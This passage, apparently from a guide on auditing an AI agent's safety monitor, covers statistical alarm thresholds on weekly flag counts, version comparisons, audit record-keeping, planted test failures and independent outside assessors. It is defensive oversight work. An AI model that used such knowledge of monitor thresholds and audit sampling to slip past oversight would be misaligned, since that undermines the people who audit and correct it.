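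The weekly number of flags is a signal that takes even less work to collect. If the monitor flags 1% of a million independent transcripts, chance moves the total by only about 100 from week to week, so a rise from 10,000 to 10,500 would stand out. Real weeks vary more because a sale or an outage affects thousands of customers at once, so the auditor should base the alarm threshold on the variation in past weeks.

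A rise in flags could come from the agent, the monitor or the customers. The company can separate these if it keeps old versions:

| Comparison | What a difference points to |
|---|---|
| Old and new agent on the same saved tasks, with the same monitor | The agent has changed |
| Old and new monitor on the same transcripts | The monitor has changed |
| Mix of task types now and during the audit | Customers are using the agent differently |

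False alarms add up over a year of weekly checks, so the auditor needs either a much stricter threshold for each week or an e-process.

### Records for an outside reader

Someone who wasn't involved should be able to repeat the calculations and see where judgment entered. The company should keep:

- the exact claim, the dates it covers and the total number of tasks, including those that the monitor never scored
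- every version of the agent, its instructions, its tools and the monitor, with the dates of each change
- the allocation rule, the fingerprints from the draw and each selected case's inclusion probability
- the result of every selected case, including unread ones and disagreements between reviewers
- the number of failures that auditors planted and the number that each stage caught
- every real failure, what the company did about it and how long that took
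- any departure from the plan, with the reason and the date
- who paid the auditors, what they could see and who could block or edit their findings

A public summary will rarely include all of this, partly because transcripts contain private data and some details would help an attacker. An outside assessor can inspect the confidential records and publish a judgment. Researchers from METR and Redwood interviewed about a dozen OpenAI staff and had access to the company's code, its internal documents, and the monitor's prompts and settings. They shared their full 61-page report with OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

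In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, cool-off periods, disputes and publication. For a review plan like this one, the most useful power for the assessors would be drawing the random sample themselves from the complete log.
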